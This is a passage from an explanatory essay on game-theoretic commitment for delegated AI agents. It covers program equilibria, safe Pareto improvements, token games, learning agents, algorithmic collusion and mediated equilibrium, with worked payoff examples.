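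*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how the number of simulations can grow without limit when there are three players. Each simulation has to simulate two others, so it starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below one half.

Some of these methods suit AI agents better than others. Comparing two files works even if nobody understands them, so it would work for the billions of numbers that make up a language model. Proving how such a model will behave is much harder than proving how a short program will behave. Simulation needs no proof, but it requires a full copy of the other side's agent, which most companies would not hand over.

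### What commitments can achieve in principle

Kalai and colleagues' commitment folk theorem, which covers two-person games, goes further than Tennenholtz's result because it lets the players coordinate their random choices. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Fighting is a dominant strategy, so both fight. If they instead tossed a coin to decide who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average.

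Tennenholtz's programs can randomise only independently of each other, so the best equal result is 3.125 each, when each player fights five eighths of the time. Kalai and colleagues raise this to 5 each with a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, a fixed rule adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Under a plan that gives both players equal chances, player 1 gets the 10 if the result is below 0.5, and player 2 gets it otherwise. As long as one player picks a number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other picks. If the plans don't match, both players carry out their fallback action, which here is to fight. A player who submits a different plan gets 2 instead of 5.

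The same method works for every individually rational outcome, so it is a weak guide to which one will happen. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an estate agent's office with an unlimited stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually solve this, but it is less likely to help when the parties disagree about what would happen without a contract. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither sees a coin toss as an improvement.

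### Treating a harmless outcome as a war

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements the parties can reach without settling that disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each delegates the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. A country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country without an army loses 5 if the other has one, because the armed country invades. Having an army is therefore always better, so both countries arm by default. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war.

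The improvement is to tell both commissions to choose only between demanding without an army and refraining without an army, and to treat the outcome where both demand as if it were war. In the table, the first number is for country 1.

| | With armies (the default) | Without armies, as the commissions must value it | Without armies, as it really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
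| **Only country 1 demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only country 2 demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have avoided war, the countries get what they would have got anyway. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The new instructions therefore leave neither country worse off, however likely war was. For example, if the commissions would have played the equilibrium in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

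The false valuation is essential because pretending that the clash is a war keeps each side's reason to back down. If the countries disarmed and told their commissions the truth, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and each would get 1. A country that expected the other to back down, and so expected 2, would refuse to disarm on those terms.

These delegates are badly aligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measure. Over the four outcomes without armies, a commission's individual alignment with its country is only about 0.44 under the Euclidean norm. The misalignment concerns a single outcome, and it leaves both countries at least as well off as the default does.

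Each instruction has to depend on the other, because if country 1 disarmed unconditionally, country 2 could send an army and get 5. So each instruction is a program that reads the other side's instruction. A commission plays the unarmed game if the other commission has the same instruction, and the original game otherwise.

The argument rests on two assumptions about how the delegates play:

- They never choose an option that is strictly dominated, and removing such an option doesn't change what they do.
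- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Both assumptions are weaker than a prediction of what the delegates will do, but the one about names and scales could fail for AI agents. A language model trained on many texts about war may be more cautious about armies than about an unarmed dispute, whatever payoffs its instructions assign. If a delegate makes more demands when no lives are at stake, some peaceful outcomes would become clashes, and a country that would have received 2 would receive only 1.

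Finding these improvements can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) is about how someone choosing from a list of games can tell whether one is safely better than another. This is also hard in general, but under natural assumptions like the two above, simple steps of inference are enough to find every safe improvement that follows, and a computer can carry them out efficiently.

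### Would each side agree?

An agreement that makes everyone better off may still fail if each side fears that accepting it will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both principals get nothing.

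Assistants that can read each other's code can still pick different slots. Suppose each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on its own slot but gives way to any program that never yields. Each principal's best response is then to submit a program that never yields, and if both do so, the assistants pick different slots.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step in which the two sides' programs renegotiate with each other, unlike the secret renegotiation between a principal and its own agent, which weakens commitments. Each program computes what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs select the same better outcome, they play that outcome. Otherwise they follow their original plans. A principal loses nothing by adding this step, provided the other side doesn't punish programs for being willing to renegotiate.

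The programs could still name different improvements. In an extended version, each program instead outputs a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the two programs select an outcome that is in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about what the players believe, each player has no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee every player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each principal, so a principal does at least as well as by giving in completely. The theory can't guarantee more, because players may still hold out for different outcomes above the minimum.

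The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, lists weak points in this result in a published research agenda. The result assumes that both sides commit at the same moment and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The group also acknowledges that the more elaborate algorithm needs reworking, because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

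Another difficulty is that a country may appoint a more aggressive commission once a clash over the desert does no harm, much as people with insurance may drive less carefully. The other country would foresee this and might refuse the agreement. One proposed solution is for a country to accept an agreement only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made after a refusal.

The order of events also matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, both are committed and no deal is possible. Faster and firmer commitments make this failure more likely, unless each side's commitment accommodates the other's.

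### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

An agreement to change the delegates' goals works only if each side can verify the goals of the other's delegate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that verifying them requires the delegate's decision-making to be highly transparent. They look instead for promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do.

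In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or announce its claim diplomatically. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both send their navies, each loses 10. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory. International outrage makes that a losing move against a country that claims less, so neither would do it by default. But if both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1, a larger total than any outcome they would normally reach.

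The countries can use this with what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, then both reveal what they wrote. The papers have no effect themselves, but the countries have promised in advance what they will really do after each result. For example, if only country 1 writes "navy", they hold a lottery with a two-thirds chance of an outcome worth 8 to country 1 and −1 to country 2, and a one-third chance of the reverse. On average, this gives country 1 a payoff of 5 and country 2 a payoff of 2, where the original game would have given them 5 and 0.

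The other promises also turn an original payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. Two announcements give each country 3.2 instead of 2, and two navies leave each with a loss of 4 instead of 10. (The paper gives this last loss as 5.5, but the formula and a lottery with equal chances of peace and war both give 4.) Because every payoff changes by the same formula, the countries should write on paper what they would otherwise have done, and both gain in every case.

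A court or a watching public can tell whether the countries kept these promises without knowing how they think, which makes token games easier to enforce than altered goals. But the players don't need delegates for token games, so AI agents are not essential to them.

### How often do safe improvements exist?

The examples above have convenient payoffs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested how common these opportunities are in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player.

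| What the players can commit to | Share of games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Altered goals for delegates | 6.4% |
| Altered goals, with payments between players | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game, with the option to destroy some of one's own gains | 10.6% |
| Token game, with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make the largest difference, but in most of the games where they make an improvement possible, only one player can gain, and the other neither gains nor loses. These one-sided cases account for 71% of the improvements in the last row. A player with nothing to gain has little reason to sign and may demand a share of the other's gain. The payoffs in these games are also random, unlike those in real conflicts, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often people could use them.

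The paper also brings in an outside party. In a game of Chicken, two drivers might get 3 each if both swerve and lose 9 each if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Every outcome except the crash totals 6, so no payment between the drivers can safely make both better off. But they can play a token version and promise never to crash in reality. If both choose "dare" in that version, they pay an outsider 24, which leaves them with the same combined loss of 18 as a crash. Before playing, they sell the right to this payment. If the outsider expects each driver to dare one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers split that amount and keep it whatever happens.

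The players receive money first and pay when things go badly, which is the reverse of buying insurance. The outsider may gain or lose, so the improvement is safe only for the players. The players must also make no other promises before the sale, or they could raise the price by committing to dare more often.

### Agents that learn

Many automated agents, such as those that bid in online auctions, adjust to results rather than follow a fixed strategy that others could read. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), the computer scientists Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan asked whether users should tell such agents their true goals. Each user reports a goal to an agent, the agents play repeatedly, and the users get the long-run results. The agents minimise regret, which here means that over many rounds they do about as well as the best single action would have done. Kolumbus and Nisan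 found that users often gain by misreporting their goals.

The quantity duopoly shows why. If both owners tell their agents the true unit cost of 10 and the agents settle at the equilibrium, each firm makes 30 units and each owner earns 900, as before. If only owner 1 reports a cost of 0, agent 1 produces more, agent 2 learns to produce less, and they settle at about 36.7 and 26.7 units. Owner 1 then earns about 978 and owner 2 about 711. If both report 0, each earns about 778, which gives the owners the same Prisoner's Dilemma that sales bonuses created.

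Here owner 2 never has to see the false report, because a learning agent reacts to what the other firm actually produces. With secret contracts, a bonus had no effect because the rival could not react to it. A learning agent also won't resent the other firm and refuse to cut back, as the student managers in Berlin seem to have done. The commitment still depends on owner 1 keeping the false report in place. Once firm 2 has cut back to 26.7 units, owner 1 could earn about 1,003 by switching to a true report, until agent 2 adjusted again.

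Users don't always benefit from misreporting to their agents. Another of Kolumbus and Nisan's 2022 papers, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that users should report truthfully in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to one user and $6 to another, and the agents settle at the usual equilibrium, in which the first user wins at about $6. The first user would still win at about $6 by reporting $8, but would lose the item by reporting $5. If the second user reported $9, the first user would still win, but at a higher price. If the second user reported $11, they would win and pay about $10 for something worth $6 to them. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, users do have a reason to misreport to their agents, even though people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the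 item is worth to them.

An agent's learning speed can also be a commitment. Suppose firm 1's agent revises its output once a month, while firm 2's adapts within hours. Agent 1 then sees what each output earns after agent 2 has responded, so it can learn to act like a firm that moves first. In the duopoly, agent 1 would settle at 45 units and agent 2 at 22.5, earning owner 1 about 1,013 and owner 2 about 506. Each owner would therefore want the slower agent. If both agents kept producing 45 units, the price would fall to 10 and neither owner would earn anything.

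When firms compete on price, the one with the faster agent has the advantage. In the earlier example of two coffee brands, one slow agent would raise the prices of both brands almost exactly as much as a charge on one manager did. Both owners would gain, but the owner of the fast agent would gain more.

### Choosing an agent that would rather walk away

Hadfield and Koh call the stage at which people choose their bargaining agents' preferences a "preference selection game". The earlier bicycle sale, which creates a gain of $40, illustrates the risk they warn about. Suppose each side can appoint either an ordinary agent or a tough one that prefers no deal to getting less than $30 of the gain, and that the agents know each other's type.

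| | Buyer's agent is ordinary | Buyer's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent is ordinary** | $20, $20 | $10, $30 |
| **Seller's agent is tough** | $30, $10 | $0, $0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each side wants a tough agent if the other has an ordinary one, and an ordinary agent if the other has a tough one. If they can't coordinate, in equilibrium each chooses a tough agent half the time. The sale then fails a quarter of the time, and each side gets $15 on average instead of $20.

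A user might need only a line of text to make an AI agent tough, but this works as a commitment only if the other side can see the toughness and believe it. In Project Deal, where agents could not read each other's instructions, aggressive instructions had no clear effect.

### What people do with programmed delegates

Experiments suggest that delegation can help people keep to a cooperative plan. In the collective-risk dilemma, group members decide over several rounds how much of their money to put towards a shared target. If the group misses the target, everyone risks losing what they kept. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues reported in 2022 that groups contributed more and succeeded more often when people chose agents in advance to play for them. Choosing an agent in advance stops people from giving in to temptation halfway through or reacting angrily to a member who contributes little.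 The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

A 2025 study by Inês Terrucha and colleagues found a drawback to this rigidity. People who programmed their own agents contributed more than people who played for themselves, but their groups did not reach the target more often. Some groups narrowly missed it because of small errors in the programs. A person could have noticed the shortfall in the last round and covered it.

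In pricing, a delegate that helps sellers cooperate may harm buyers. Hans-Theo Normann and colleagues tested this in 2025 with participants who ran competing firms over many rounds. Some had access to a self-learning algorithm that had learned to collude. In one version, they could hand pricing over to it at the start of each repeated game. In another, they could follow or override its recommendations. Prices were lower in both versions than when participants had no algorithm. An algorithm that keeps prices high when it competes with other algorithms may therefore fail to do so when people decide when to use it.

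Participants used the algorithm more when they could override it. That preference is a problem for any theory that treats delegation as commitment, because an agent doesn't commit its owner to anything if the owner can overrule it at any time.

### The same tools can support a cartel

The experiment by Normann and colleagues offers some reassurance about collusion, but it did not test programs that read each other. In the quantity duopoly, each owner could submit a program that makes 22.5 units if the other program is identical and 30 units if it isn't. Each owner then earns 1,012.5, the most that both can earn at once. An owner who submits a different program earns at most 900, so neither gains by switching.

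Buyers pay 55 instead of 40, and their surplus falls by 787.5, from 1,800 to 1,012.5, while the two owners together gain 225. The firms don't have to punish each other over time or exchange messages after the programs start. A regulator with access to both programs could find the agreement in the code, which is easier than uncovering a secret understanding between managers. But a rule that forced firms to publish their pricing programs would also give them what they need to collude.

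Safe Pareto improvements carry a similar risk because they are safe only for the parties who agree to them. If two firms used one to avoid a price war, their customers would be worse off.

### Proving which agent is running

All the results on program equilibrium assume that each side sees the program the other actually runs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this setting idealised and leave relaxing the assumption to future work. In practice, an agent usually communicates with its counterpart through messages. A user can send the other side a copy of the agent's instructions, but this doesn't prove that the agent is running on them.

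Even genuine instructions are not enough, because the same instructions can produce different results on different models, as they did in Project Deal. The other side would need to verify the model, the instructions and anything else the agent can read, such as a private note from its owner about when to ignore the instructions. It would also need assurance that none of these will change before the agent acts. Secure hardware can sign a record of the program it has loaded, but both sides then have to trust the hardware's maker.

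Partial evidence may still be useful, since commitments in laboratory experiments kept much of their value when others saw them with occasional errors. But errors are more dangerous when an owner can choose what the other side sees than when they are random, because they will all favour that owner.

Parties who can't inspect each other's agents can sometimes make the action itself binding. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that carry out a payment when certain conditions hold. Everyone can read the code that will run, and neither side can replace it. Smart contracts suit payments and token games better than promises about how an agent will negotiate.

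### Handing the decision to a mediator

Both sides can also get around the problem by trusting the same agent. In work on what they call mediated equilibrium, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a mediator that acts for any player who hands over their decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and to defect for a player who does so alone.

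If both players hand control to the mediator, each gets 3. If only one does, the mediator defects on that player's behalf, and the other gets at most 1. Handing over control is never worse than keeping it, whatever the other player does. The players don't have to read each other's code, only verify one program instead of two, and the mediator has no stake in the result. For AI agents, the mediator could be a service that both users already rely on. But a mediator for two competing firms could just as easily run a cartel, and whoever controls the mediator can favour one side.

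The mediator's power comes from acting for the players. If it can only send private advice, the players can ignore it, and it can't change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting is better whatever the advice. Kalai and colleagues also compare advice with commitments that respond to each other, using the game of fighting or relinquishing. The players can get 5 each with such commitments but never more than 2 each with advice alone, because each does better by fighting even when told to relinquish.
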